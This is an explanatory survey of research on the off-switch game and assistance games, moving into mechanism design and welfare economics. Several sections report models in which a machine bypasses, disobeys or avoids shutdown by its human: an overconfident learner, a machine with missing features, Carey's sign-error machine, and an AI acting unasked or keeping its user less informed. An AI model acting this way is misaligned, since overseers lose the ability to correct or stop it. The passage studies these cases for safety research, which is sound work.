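Learning threatens deference more than this amount of noise does. Suppose the machine starts with σ = 1 and makes 15 observations of what the person wants, each with an error variance of 1. If the observations leave its estimate at μ = 1, σ falls to 0.25, and the highest noise level at which the machine still defers falls from 0.5 to 0.031. A person with β = 0.2 chooses as well as before, but the machine now does better by bypassing her. She gains 0.010 on average from being bypassed if the machine's beliefs are accurate, but if it has become too confident, it bypasses her when it should have asked.

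Designers could try to prevent this by keeping the machine unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a machine that serves many customers and gets a noisy reading of what each one wants. The machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched what Bayes' rule implied. Adding uncertainty beyond that strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more plans to choose from.

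Errors that are equally likely at high and low stakes do more damage. Neth considers an assistant that might mishear "yes" as "no" or "no" as "yes". In the first hotel example, asking is still worthwhile unless the assistant mishears more than about 31 percent of answers. In the confident example, where the assistant is 90 percent sure of what its user wants, the limit is about 1.2 percent, so an assistant that mishears one answer in fifty should not ask her.

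### Mistakes in one direction

To give the human a consistent bias instead of random error, suppose that she approves a plan only if it is worth more than some threshold *t*. A rational person has *t* = 0. With μ = σ = 1, the incentive to wait is

Δ = φ(*t* − 1) − Φ(*t* − 1)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area to its left.

| Human approves plans worth more than | Δ |
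|---|---|
| −1 | 0.031 |
| −0.5 | 0.063 |
| 0 (rational) | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.044 |
| 0.70 | about 0 |
| 1 | −0.101 |

A human who approves too readily never gives this machine a reason to act alone. She lets some bad plans through, but the machine would have carried those out anyway, and she still stops the worst ones. A human who is too cautious blocks good plans, and once her threshold passes about 0.70, she loses more by blocking good plans than she gains by blocking bad ones. A slight bias in either direction does little harm, because the loss grows with the square of the bias, as it did for Akerlof and Yellen's firms.

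The result also depends on μ, the machine's initial estimate of the plan's value. If μ is −1 instead of 1, a machine that didn't wait for the human would switch itself off. It then has no reason to avoid a cautious human, but it would rather switch off than consult someone who approves anything worth more than about −0.70. So in this model a biased human causes a machine to act without permission only if she is too cautious about a plan the machine expects to be good. *Human Control* (2023), by Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, lists conditions that guarantee a machine in a CIRL game shuts down when it should. One condition is that the human never asks for a shutdown when carrying on would be better.

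Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, looked for a rule that covers any belief and any pattern of error. Their rule needs five numbers: the probability that the plan is good, its average value if it is good and if it is bad, and the probability that the human decides correctly in each case. In the first hotel example, if she accepts 90 percent of good bookings and rejects 80 percent of bad ones, asking is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 30 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 14.6, which is still better than booking at once.

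The rule multiplies average values by average error rates, which is correct only if the human is as likely to make a large mistake as a small one. A noisily rational human makes mostly small mistakes, so the rule underrates her. With μ = σ = 1 and β = 0.5, it gives a Δ of −0.086, although the true value is zero.

### Machines with the wrong model

The results so far assume that the machine knows exactly how error-prone the human is and considers every goal she might have. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines what happens when these assumptions are wrong. In its game, the human gives a series of orders, and the machine learns about her reward parameter θ from them and decides each time whether to obey.

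They first proved a version of the off-switch theorem for a machine with a correct model. The best such machine obeys every order if and only if the human is rational. If she makes mistakes, it sometimes does better by disobeying, and it disobeys more as it learns. Eventually it follows an order only if that order is best for her.

A machine whose model leaves out something she cares about may disobey her correct orders too. Suppose a machine describes cups of coffee only by size and price, and a medium cup is exactly halfway between a small and a large on both. However the machine weights size and price, the medium never scores higher than both the others. If she orders a medium because a large would keep her awake, the machine can only treat the order as a mistake, and it brings her a small or a large.

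In simulations by Milli and colleagues, machines whose models lacked some relevant features obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than a machine that simply obeyed. Machines with unnecessary features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than an obedient machine. The theorem's conclusion therefore holds when the model has too many features but can fail when it has too few. In his AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell attributed many failures of real systems to missing features. For example, he said Facebook could measure how much people engaged with the site but not how much they regretted it.

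Milli and colleagues also proposed a test for missing features. The machine obeys the human's first ten orders regardless, and checks whether each one, taken alone, could be the best choice for some θ. If more than a few have no such explanation, the machine's model is probably missing something, and it should go on obeying. In simulations, the test improved the performance of machines with missing features and did not hurt the others. The test works for a machine that ignores its prior beliefs and uses the θ under which her orders are most probable. Such a machine also acts the same even if its designers have misjudged her noise level, whereas the theoretically optimal machine may not.

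A programming error can be worse than a missing feature. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a plan is worth 2 to the human if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1, and the two are equally likely. One time in ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign, and the machine calculates that the plan is worth 54 when θ is 1. The faulty machine therefore calculates that the plan is good for either value of θ, so it has no reason to obey the human's order to shut down, even if the order changes its estimate of θ. It causes a loss of 50 in 5 percent of games. That is an average loss of 2.5 across all games, which is more than the 2 that any single game can earn.

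The theorem still holds for this machine's calculations. It guarantees a positive incentive to wait only if the machine considers it possible that the plan is bad, and the faulty machine rules this out. Carey concludes that the theorem is "no substitute for a working shutdown button". If the programmers force the machine to obey a shutdown order, the human can earn 0.9 on average in the same game. This safeguard fails if the machine can avoid the situations in which the button works. Carey therefore recommends a small, separate shutdown module whose code programmers can verify, and a machine that has no incentive to get around it.

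### A rational human with less information

Even a rational human can choose badly if she doesn't know what the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the human perfectly rational but lets each player see things the other cannot. In its main example, a user asks an AI to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows which version its deletion code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

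| | Code written for 1.0 | Code written for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, she should refuse when she has version 1.0, because running the code would be worth −1 on average. She should agree when she has version 2.0, because running it would be worth 2 on average. The average payoff is then 1. The two do better if the AI runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. The code then runs in three of the four cases, for an average of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So the best AI sometimes acts without asking, even though the human never makes a mistake.

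Garber and colleagues proved that the original result still holds if the human knows everything the AI has observed, even if neither of them knows everything that matters. It also holds if the AI can tell her everything it has observed. Otherwise, giving her more information can make the AI defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, if she can see only the first digit of her version number, the AI should always ask. If she can see the whole number, the AI does best to run one kind of code without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but she has less control. In other examples, the AI defers less after it loses some information, or after it becomes able to send her an extra message.

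One reason is that she also learns from the AI's decision to ask. If it asks only about newer code, she knows which code it has. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, a 2026 paper on a related game, includes a case in which the AI always asks, so the human can't learn from its asking which situation she is in and has to give the same answer in all of them.

Garber and colleagues also studied a human who does not consider why the AI is asking, which relaxes CIRL's assumption that she understands the AI. Giving this person more information can leave her worse off, so an AI built to help her might have a reason to keep her less informed.

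Garber and colleagues argue that an AI that bypasses a human for her own benefit is still a concern, because the payoffs in the game may not include everything she cares about. An AI that maximizes those payoffs could then be wrong to avoid shutdown, just as a machine with missing features could be.

### How far the insight generalizes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the off-switch game to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a simple model that stands in for many complicated situations. They believe the off-switch game's "core insights", that machines should be uncertain about the quality of their actions, also apply to situations with many people, many machines, communication and deception. They reason that a machine defers to a person if it is unsure what she wants and expects her to choose well, and that neither condition depends on the details of the game.

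The best support for this comes from Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, who replaced the machine's given belief with one that it learns from data. The human first reports her choices between pairs of options, such as risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. The machine estimates her utility from these choices and then decides whether to try a new recipe, keep the old one or ask her. They proved that asking a rational human is never worse than the alternatives. If she makes random errors, asking is never best for a machine without uncertainty, and whether it is best for an uncertain machine depends on the numbers. They reached the same main conclusion, that the machine must be uncertain for deferring to be best, for a human who makes no random errors but cannot tell apart options of nearly equal value.

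They also ran 1,000 simulations in which the machine learned from 30 noisy choices. A machine that kept only its best estimate of the person's utility never asked her anything. Machines that kept a distribution over possible utilities sometimes did, and the choice among three methods of approximating that distribution made little difference. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), they add that a person forced to choose between options she cannot compare will look error-prone to the machine. A later section discusses this difficulty.

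This supports a modest version of the insight, that a machine will defer to an imperfect human for her benefit only if it is uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also conclude, more strongly, that greater uncertainty gives a machine a stronger incentive to keep its off switch. This holds in their game, where the limit on β rises with σ², but Garber and colleagues' examples show that it can fail when the human and the machine have different information. The kind of uncertainty also matters, because Carey's faulty machine was uncertain about θ but still calculated that its plan carried no risk.

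Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the machine in their game can learn only from the human's decision about the switch. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. They left games with several rounds to later work. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models such a game, in which an AI repeatedly chooses between acting and asking, and includes the off-switch game as a special case. But its AI defers because of rewards it has learned, not because it is uncertain about what the human wants.

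## Designs that work only if people play their part exactly

The off-switch theorem requires the human to make one correct decision. Other results about assistance games require her to follow a whole strategy, chosen with the machine's reasoning in mind. Economists rely on a similar assumption when they design mechanisms, which are sets of rules for auctions, matching systems and contracts. They prove that a mechanism gives good results if participants find their best strategies. In experiments, many participants fail to find them, even when the best strategy is to tell the truth.

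### Bidding what a thing is worth

In a second-price auction, each bidder submits one sealed bid. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a painting is worth $40 to one bidder. The table shows what she gains from three possible bids.

| Highest rival bid | She bids $30 | She bids $40 | She bids $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | $15 | $15 | $15 |
| $35 | $0 | $5 | $5 |
| $45 | $0 | $0 | −$5 |
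| $55 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Bidding $50 instead of $40 changes the result only if the highest rival bid is between the two, and then she pays more than the painting is worth to her. Bidding $30 can only make her miss a chance to buy it for less than $40. So $40 is her best bid whatever the others do. Economists call a mechanism strategy-proof if telling the truth is always at least as good as any other strategy. William Vickrey, who analyzed this auction in 1961, thought it would save bidders effort, because they would only have to work out what the item was worth to them.

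Vickrey also saw that the auction is equivalent to an ascending one, in which the price rises until only one bidder is left. Li (2024), in *Designing Simple Mechanisms*, describes a 1987 experiment by John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin that compared the two. Each subject played one format 30 times, with a new value each time. The price matched the theory in 76 percent of the ascending auctions but in at most 20 percent of the sealed-bid ones. Subjects in the sealed-bid auctions tended to bid too much, even with practice.

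Higher stakes do not reliably help either. American medical graduates get their first jobs through a clearinghouse, where they submit a ranking of hospital programs. The algorithm tries each applicant's first choice, then her second, and so on, and ranking a long shot first does not hurt her chances at the other programs. The system is strategy-proof for nearly all practical purposes, and the organizers advise applicants to rank programs in their true order of preference. Yet Li reports that 17 percent of applicants in one survey said they had not done so. In *An experimental investigation of preference misrepresentation in the residency match*, Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018) gave 1,714 medical students a similar task, with incentives, just after the real match, and 23 percent misreported their preferences. Some applicants may misreport because they take into account how competitive they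 are. In *Misunderstanding the Match*, Schnapp, Ulrich and colleagues (2020) surveyed 140 students at one Midwestern medical school and found that 63 percent expected their competitiveness to influence their ranking at least moderately.

### Fines that invite revenge

Economists have also designed mechanisms for harder problems, such as contracts that depend on something a court cannot check. Moore and Repullo (1988) proved that in most economic settings a mechanism with at most three stages can carry out almost any rule for choosing outcomes, if participants reason backward from the last stage. Economists call this subgame-perfect implementation.

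In a simple version, a good is worth either 10 or 20 to a buyer. She and the seller both know which, and they have agreed that she will pay half its value.

1. The buyer states the value. If the seller accepts her statement, she pays half of it.
2. If she says 10, the seller may challenge her. She then pays a fine of 30.
3. The seller must now offer her the good for 15. If she buys it, he keeps the price and her fine. If she refuses, he pays a fine of 30 too, and both fines go to a third party.

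A buyer who lied gains 5 by accepting the offer at the last stage, while a truthful buyer would lose 5 by accepting it. The seller should therefore challenge only lies, and the buyer should foresee this and not lie, so nobody pays a fine if everyone is rational.

But a buyer caught lying may be angry enough to refuse the offer. Refusing costs her only 5 and leaves the seller with a loss of 30 instead of a gain of 45. Letting the lie pass would have earned him 5, so he should challenge her only if he thinks the chance of a refusal is below 53 percent.

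Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2015) found in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* that such mechanisms often failed to make people tell the truth in the laboratory, even when buyer and seller both knew the good's value exactly. In *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021) traced failures to retaliation. Large fines provoked people to strike back at legitimate challenges. The researchers then added a taste for reciprocity, which the original theorem had left out. They used the larger model to explain their subjects' behavior and help design a new mechanism under which most people told the truth.

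### Making the best choice obvious

Li proposed a more general repair in 2017. In the sealed-bid auction, a bidder can see that $40 is her best bid only by going through the possible rival bids case by case. She can skip this in the ascending auction. If the price is $30, quitting gains her nothing, and the worst that can happen if she stays in until $40 is that she also gains nothing. Once the price passes $40, quitting still gains her nothing, but staying can only lose her money.

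Li calls a strategy obviously dominant if its worst possible result is at least as good as the best possible result of any other strategy, judged from the point where the two first differ. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if telling the truth is obviously dominant for everyone. The sealed-bid auction is not obviously strategy-proof. If a painting is worth $40 to a bidder, bidding $40 may gain nothing, while bidding $50 could win the painting for almost nothing and gain nearly $40.

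The idea has worked well outside auctions of single items. When Li had groups of four people take turns, in random order, picking from four prizes, 93 percent of games ended as the theory predicted. When the subjects submitted complete rankings instead, only 64 percent of games did, though other economists attribute some of this gap to loss aversion rather than mistakes. The US government used an obviously strategy-proof design to buy broadcasting rights from television stations, as part of a spectrum auction that finished in 2017. Each station received a series of falling offers and only had to decide whether the latest was still worth more than staying on the air. The software that set the offers had to track up to 2.7 million possible cases of interference, but the stations did not need to understand how it worked.

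A choice can meet this definition and still be hard. If White can force a win from a chess position, the winning strategy is obviously dominant, because its worst result is a win and no other strategy can do better. Players still miss it, because they cannot plan far enough ahead.

Recent evidence also casts doubt on the idea that ascending auctions work because they are obviously strategy-proof. Zhang (2026), in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*, cites an experiment by Yves Breitmoser and Sebastian Schweighofer-Kodritsch in which subjects submitted a sealed bid and then watched a rising clock act on it. This auction is not obviously strategy-proof, yet it removed about half of the difference in mistakes between sealed and ascending auctions. Letting subjects bid as the clock rose, which makes the auction obviously strategy-proof, removed another 12 percent, too little to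 distinguish from chance. Zhang thinks the clock helps because it draws attention to neighboring bids. A bidder comparing $40 with $41 has only one case to think about, and a series of such comparisons leads her to the right bid. Subjects may also have learned from seeing the results of their bids.

Designers who insist on obvious strategy-proofness have to give up some outcomes. An ascending auction still gives a single item to the person who values it most, but with several items designers can lose a good deal. *Impossibilities for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2023) proves limits on the total value that such auctions can guarantee. *On the approximation guarantee of obviously strategyproof mechanisms* (2018) notes that the known designs do quite poorly on several problems compared with ordinary strategy-proof ones.

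The medical match is an even harder case because it is meant to produce a stable matching, in which no applicant and hospital would both prefer each other to the partners they got. Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski proved in 2018 that no mechanism that always produces a stable matching is obviously strategy-proof. Organizers could let applicants pick hospitals one at a time in random order, which would make the right choice obvious, but hospitals would have no say in whom they got.

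### A private code

CIRL requires more of the human than any of these mechanisms does. A bidder in a second-price auction has the same best bid whatever her rivals do, but the human's best action in CIRL depends on how the machine will interpret it, as it did in the game with paperclips and staples.

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) points out that a human who teaches and a machine that expects to be taught may have several codes to choose from. Suppose the human can press a red or a blue button to request a red or a blue object. If the machine interprets the blue button as a request for the red object, she should press blue when she wants red, and the machine is then right to interpret it that way. The original solution to CIRL avoids this problem by assuming that the two players coordinate perfectly before the game starts. Fisac and colleagues call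 this assumption "nontrivial" when one of the players is a person.

In his interview on AXRP, Hadfield-Menell said that if the human loses nothing by her actions, she can use them as symbols and tell the machine almost anything about what she wants, but he called this "an incredibly brittle solution". If the two players use different codes, there is no limit to how badly the machine may do, and with many codes a small change would make it pursue the opposite of what she wants.

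Suppose she needs eight bags of coffee. She could put bags in a basket one at a time while the machine counts, which takes eight actions. Or they could agree on a binary code, in which four presses of a left or right button stand for any number from 0 to 15, and eight is right, left, left, left. The code is twice as fast, but a mistake can matter much more. If she miscounts by one bag at the basket, the machine orders seven or nine, and the loss is 1, using the squared error as in the earlier coffee orders. If she gets the first button wrong, the machine orders none, and the loss is 64. If the machine reads the presses in reverse, it orders one bag even if she makes no mistake.

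Hadfield-Menell compared such codes with learning by imitation, in which the person just does the task as well as she can. She conveys less this way, but the method assumes only that people do roughly what they want and that their worst mistakes are rare.

### Teaching a machine to cook

In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) measured how much depends on the human's teaching. In their simulations, a human and a robot make a meal together, and only the human knows the recipe. On each turn, the human and the robot can each prepare one unit of an ingredient or wait. A sandwich takes one unit of meat and two of bread, and tomato soup takes one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes.

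The robot starts with meat, which both recipes need. If the human wants soup, she prepares tomatoes. If she wants a sandwich, she waits. Slicing bread would look more helpful than waiting, but soup needs bread too, so the robot could not tell which meal she wants. The robot knows she would have prepared tomatoes for soup, so when she waits, it infers that she wants a sandwich. They each slice one piece of bread to finish the meal.

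Earlier methods for solving such games had to consider every rule that could connect the human's goal to her action. With four recipes and four actions, there are 4⁴ = 256 such rules each turn. Malik and colleagues used the fact that the human knows her own goal. Given the robot's plan, their algorithm directly calculates how valuable each action is to her, which in one test cut the computing time from 395 seconds to about a tenth of a second. The algorithm can assume that she picks the most valuable action, but it also allows for an imperfect human who follows some other rule based on those values, such as noisy choice.

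They then paired four kinds of human with robots that expected each kind. The humans either taught or acted as if they were alone, and either chose perfectly or made random errors. With three ingredients and four recipes, they made the right meal in these proportions of trials:

| Actual human | Robot expects a rational teacher | Expects a noisy teacher | Expects a rational non-teacher | Expects a noisy non-teacher |
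|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational teacher | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Noisy teacher | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Rational non-teacher | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Noisy non-teacher | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.48 |

The first column shows how often a robot built for CIRL's ideal human succeeds. Random errors hardly matter if the human teaches, but success drops to 0.74 if she doesn't teach and to 0.36 if she also makes errors. A robot that correctly expects a noisy non-teacher still succeeds only 0.48 of the time. Of the total loss of 0.64, about 0.52 therefore comes from her behavior and only 0.13 from the robot's wrong model of her. For the rational non-teacher, the robot with the right model scored 0.70, slightly less than the 0.74 with the wrong model. This is probably chance, because a robot that plans perfectly with the right model can't do worse on average.

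A wrong model does the most harm when the robot expects a noisy non-teacher but works with a rational teacher. It then succeeds only 75% of the time, because it treats her signals as weak evidence. So the experiment shows less brittleness than the binary code would suggest, because preparing tomatoes is a good sign that someone wants soup whether or not she means it as a signal, while a press of the left button means nothing without the code.

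How robust teaching is also depends on how noisy the teacher is. In a similar cooking game, Fisac and colleagues found that a teaching human and a robot with the right model succeeded 97 percent of the time when the human's noise level β was 0.2, 70 percent at 0.4, and 29 percent at 1. Without teaching, the rates were 46, 38 and 24 percent.

Whether real people teach this way is less clear. In a pilot study by Malik and colleagues, 12 people, ten of them with technical backgrounds, cooked with both kinds of robot. The robot designed to expect teaching did clearly better when there were five possible recipes and about the same when there were fewer. Ten of the 12 participants preferred it. But the experimenters had told them which robot was a "student" expecting to be taught, and each meal took only two turns. Many participants said they had behaved similarly with both robots.

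### Asking less of the human

Three papers from 2026 try to reduce what the human has to work out. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) borrows from level-k models in behavioral game theory, in which people think only a few steps ahead. It begins with a human who ignores the robot and a robot that learns from her on the assumption that she does. A second human anticipates this simple robot, and a final robot, the one they would build, interprets the second human's actions on the assumption that she is anticipating the simple one.

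In their example, a human and a robot take turns adding blocks to a stack. Shape A needs two more blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.2 for A. The human wants A and puts a block at the side. The simple robot assumes someone who wanted B would do the same half the time, so its probability for A rises only to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one third. It puts its block on top and completes B. If she had started on top, it would also have completed B, so she cannot get A.

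The final robot avoids this by taking a block at the side to mean A, since a person who wants B and anticipates the simple robot's behavior will start on top, which makes her goal clear. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning yields an optimal pair of strategies if each goal has its own signal and she loses nothing by signaling. The proof covers the limiting case of a perfectly rational human.

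The result still depends on people teaching. If people want A a fifth of the time, the simple robot builds the right shape in 80 percent of games. The final robot is right every time with people who teach. But people who don't think about the robot start at the side half the time when they want B, and the robot then builds A, so it is right in only 60 percent of games with them. It does better overall than the simple robot only if more than half of people teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that critics have raised this kind of sensitivity, and reply that their robot gives the human more control. In the example it does, because she can always get either shape once she has learned how the robot interprets her.

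In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) let the two players learn to coordinate over many rounds. What the human wants can change from round to round, and the assistant sees her action and then the reward. The researchers measure success by regret, here the amount by which the players' total reward falls short of 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. Over T rounds, regret grows at most roughly in proportion to T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round shrinks toward zero. They also prove that no fast algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage unless a widely held belief about the limits of computation is false.

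The assistant can use any of a broad class of learning methods, but the human has to follow a prescribed algorithm that plans for both players. Designers would want the opposite, since they can program the assistant but not the person. If the players start with a shared code that links sequences of the human's actions to strategies for the assistant, the regret grows only as √T, but this again relies on an agreement made in advance.

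The third approach leaves the human with only a yes-or-no decision. In *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026) model an assistant that suggests changes to something like a design or a piece of code. A large change may be better but harder to check. In one version of their model, she accepts by the same noisy rule as the human in the off-switch game, but the difficulty of checking lowers the value that guides her answer:

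U = *v* − ρ*d*²

where *v* is how much the change improves the result for her, *d* is its size and ρ is how hard she finds it to judge large changes. In their illustration, *v* equals *d*, ρ is 0.5 and β is 1. She then accepts a change of size 1 with a probability of 62 percent, size 2 with 50 percent and size 3 with 18 percent. Her answer to a change of about size 3 tells the assistant the most about ρ. A smaller change would barely test her limits, and she would almost certainly reject a much larger one.

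So an assistant designed to learn what she can handle will sometimes propose things that it predicts she will reject. Planning for this helped in simulations when the main obstacle was the difficulty of checking, but Zhu and colleagues have not tested it on people. Of the three designs, theirs is the most like the ascending auction, because it replaces a strategy with a series of small decisions. But a bidder in an ascending auction benefits from answering each question truthfully, whereas the simulated user answers according to the formula.

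### When several people share a machine

A machine that serves several people can't assume, as it can with one, that nobody has a reason to mislead it. Suppose Ann and Ben share an office, and a machine sets the temperature to the average of what each of them demonstrates. Ann likes 20 degrees and Ben likes 24, so they get 22 if both are honest. If Ben demonstrates 28 instead, he gets the 24 he wants. Ann can bring it back to 22 by demonstrating 16, and the two can go on exaggerating until they reach the limits of the thermostat.

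Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, use a voting theorem that Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 to show that a cleverer way of combining demonstrations will not remove the problem. If people care little about the demonstrations themselves and the machine doesn't act at random, at least one person will have no strategy that is best whatever the others do, unless one person decides everything or only two outcomes are possible. In a two-person simulation, the researchers also found cases in which one person did better by taking a misleading route through a grid than by taking the route she liked best.

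One advantage of demonstrations over votes is that giving a false demonstration can be unpleasant. Suppose a person's favorite option is worth 0.5 to her each time and her second favorite 0.3, and the machine will act once after watching her. She can gain at most 0.5 by misleading it, and she loses at least 0.2 with each false demonstration. If she has to give more than five demonstrations, she will always lose more than she gains by faking over half of them. But if the machine will act 100 times, she would have to give more than 500 demonstrations for the same argument to hold. In a simple case with three people, three options and equal time for demonstrating and acting, Fickinger and colleagues calculate that demonstrating removes the opportunity to manipulate in one ninth of all possible combinations of preferences.

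Honest demonstrations can also keep a machine from finding the best compromise. Suppose three people each have a different favorite, worth 0.5 to them, and share a second choice, worth 0.45 to each. Each values the other two people's favorites at 0.025. The shared second choice is worth 1.35 to the group, and any one person's favorite is worth only 0.55. But perfectly rational people always demonstrate their favorites, so the machine gets no demonstrations of the compromise. If they were noisily rational with β = 0.1, each would pick the compromise 37 percent of the time, and it would be the most popular option overall.

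Fickinger and colleagues suggest a machine that carries out a person's choice only the first time she makes it, so that she has to work down her list of preferences. The machine also occasionally acts at random. They prove a limit on how far the result can fall short of the best one for the group, assuming that everyone plays a best response to the machine.

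## Telling preferences from mistakes

In most of the experiments in the last section, the researchers knew what their subjects wanted because they had assigned the goals. They told a bidder how much an item was worth to her, or a cook which recipe to make. Nobody assigns goals like this in ordinary life. An economist needs to know what a worker wants, as well as what she does, to say that she saves too little. A machine needs the same information to override her decision for her own good.

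Economists who stopped assuming that people are rational could still predict behavior fairly well, often by looking at what people had done in similar conditions. Judging what was good for people became much harder, because economists had also used a rational person's choices as the standard for what was good for her. Retirement saving illustrates the difference.

### A change of default

Many American employers offer a 401(k) plan, a retirement account into which workers put part of their pay and employers often add money. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2000), the study of automatic enrollment mentioned earlier, looked at a large health care and insurance company. Workers hired before April 1998 had to sign up for the plan, while the company enrolled those hired later at 3 percent of pay unless they declined.

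Madrian and Shea compared the two groups after 3 to 15 months on the job. Of the workers who had to sign up, 37 percent were contributing, compared with 86 percent of those enrolled automatically. The company had also dropped a one-year waiting period, but this made almost no difference. Among workers who had to sign up, 48.7 percent of those who had waited the full year eventually joined, compared with 49.4 percent of those whose wait the company had cut short.

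The default also affected how much people saved. Of the automatically enrolled workers who stayed in the plan, 76 percent contributed exactly 3 percent, a rate that only about 10 percent of other participants chose. The average participant's contribution fell from 7.4 to 4.4 percent of pay, though the average across all workers, including those who contributed nothing, rose from about 2.7 to 3.8 percent. Some workers probably saved less than they would have otherwise. If the default had affected only people who would have stayed out of the plan, about 53 percent of the new workers should have been contributing 3 percent. In fact 65 percent were, so about one worker in eight seems to have accepted 3 percent instead of another rate.

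Several theories predict this pattern. Workers may find changing the default a nuisance, put it off, never think about it, or take the default as advice from their employer. Without knowing which theory is right, an economist can predict that most new workers at a similar company will keep the default, but she can't say which default is better for them.

Suppose being in the plan is worth *v* dollars to a worker, and she acts as if changing her status would cost her $100. She will join only if *v* is above 100 and leave only if *v* is below −100. So if she would stay put under either default, *v* could be anything from −100 to 100. The economist can predict what she will do without knowing whether enrolling her makes her better or worse off. The $100 may be a real cost, such as hours of paperwork, or it may only describe how strongly she procrastinates. If it is real, an employer who makes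 her choose costs her $100. If it is not, making her choose costs her little and gets her the option she prefers.

### What happened to the savings

Early predictions of the effect's size were too high. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrollment, automatic increases in workers' contributions over time, or both. They compared 62,430 workers hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. They estimated that the policies raised saving by an average of 2.6 percent of income when they used the early studies' methods, but by only 0.6 percent when they included what happened later.

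Much of the difference disappeared because workers who were not automatically enrolled raised their contributions over time. Many workers also declined the automatic increases. In a larger group of 21 plans, only 43 percent of workers accepted the first increase. Some workers changed jobs before they had a right to all of their employer's contributions, and those who left withdrew 42 percent of the money in their accounts. The nine firms may not be typical, and the calculation assumes that people who leave behave the same way at a similar firm. But figures from much larger groups of workers also show heavy withdrawals and forfeited contributions.

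Choi and colleagues could correct the earlier estimates because account records show how much people saved. There is no record of how much those people wanted to save, and each of their actions has at least two explanations.

| What workers did | If it reflects what they want | If it is a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed at the 3 percent default | About 3 percent suits them | They put off choosing, or took the default as advice |
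| Declined an automatic increase | They have better uses for the money now | They gave this month's pay too much weight |
| Withdrew their savings when they left | They needed the money between jobs | They gave in to temptation |

Some withdrawals were not choices, because the law lets employers close accounts worth less than $1,000 when a worker leaves without giving instructions. Choi and colleagues mention a model in which present bias explains both the early rise in saving and the later withdrawals. In that model, inertia helps the worker save and the withdrawal harms her. But an economist who thinks she needed the money for rent would call the withdrawal sensible and say that inertia had kept her short of cash.

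### Counting only choices that agree

Rees-Jones (2024), in *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis*, reports that economists increasingly model a person's welfare separately from what leads her to choose unwisely, as O'Donoghue and Rabin did with present bias. This approach still requires someone to decide which parts of her behavior reflect her welfare.

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) tried to judge what is better for a person from her choices alone. By their rule, *x* is better for her than *y* if she never chooses *y* when *x* is available. Her choices may depend on circumstances that should not affect what is good for her, such as the default, the order of a list or an irrelevant number she has just seen. If she chooses *x* over *y* in some of these circumstances and *y* over *x* in others, the rule does not rank them.

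Suppose a worker can contribute any percentage of her pay. She contributes 3 percent if her employer enrolls her at that rate and nothing if she has to sign up, and she never contributes 15 percent. The rule ranks both 3 percent and nothing above 15 percent. But it cannot rank 3 percent against nothing, the comparison her employer needs to choose a default. The rule also gives no answer for the person in the earlier example who books an exercise class on Monday and skips it on Tuesday. We cannot tell from her choices which one to trust. Bernheim and Rangel point out that some people would trust the earlier choice because she made it away from temptation, while others would trust the later one because people appreciate rewards properly only in the moment.

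The rule's rankings never go in a circle, even when her choices are inconsistent. Suppose it ranked *a* above *b*, *b* above *c*, and *c* above *a*. If someone offered her all three, she could not choose *b* with *a* available, *c* with *b* available, or *a* with *c* available. She has to choose something, so the circle is impossible. Bernheim and Rangel also proved that no other rule that always respects her choices can rank more options than theirs. If her choices are consistent, the rule gives the same ranking as ordinary economics, and if they are only slightly inconsistent, it leaves little unranked.

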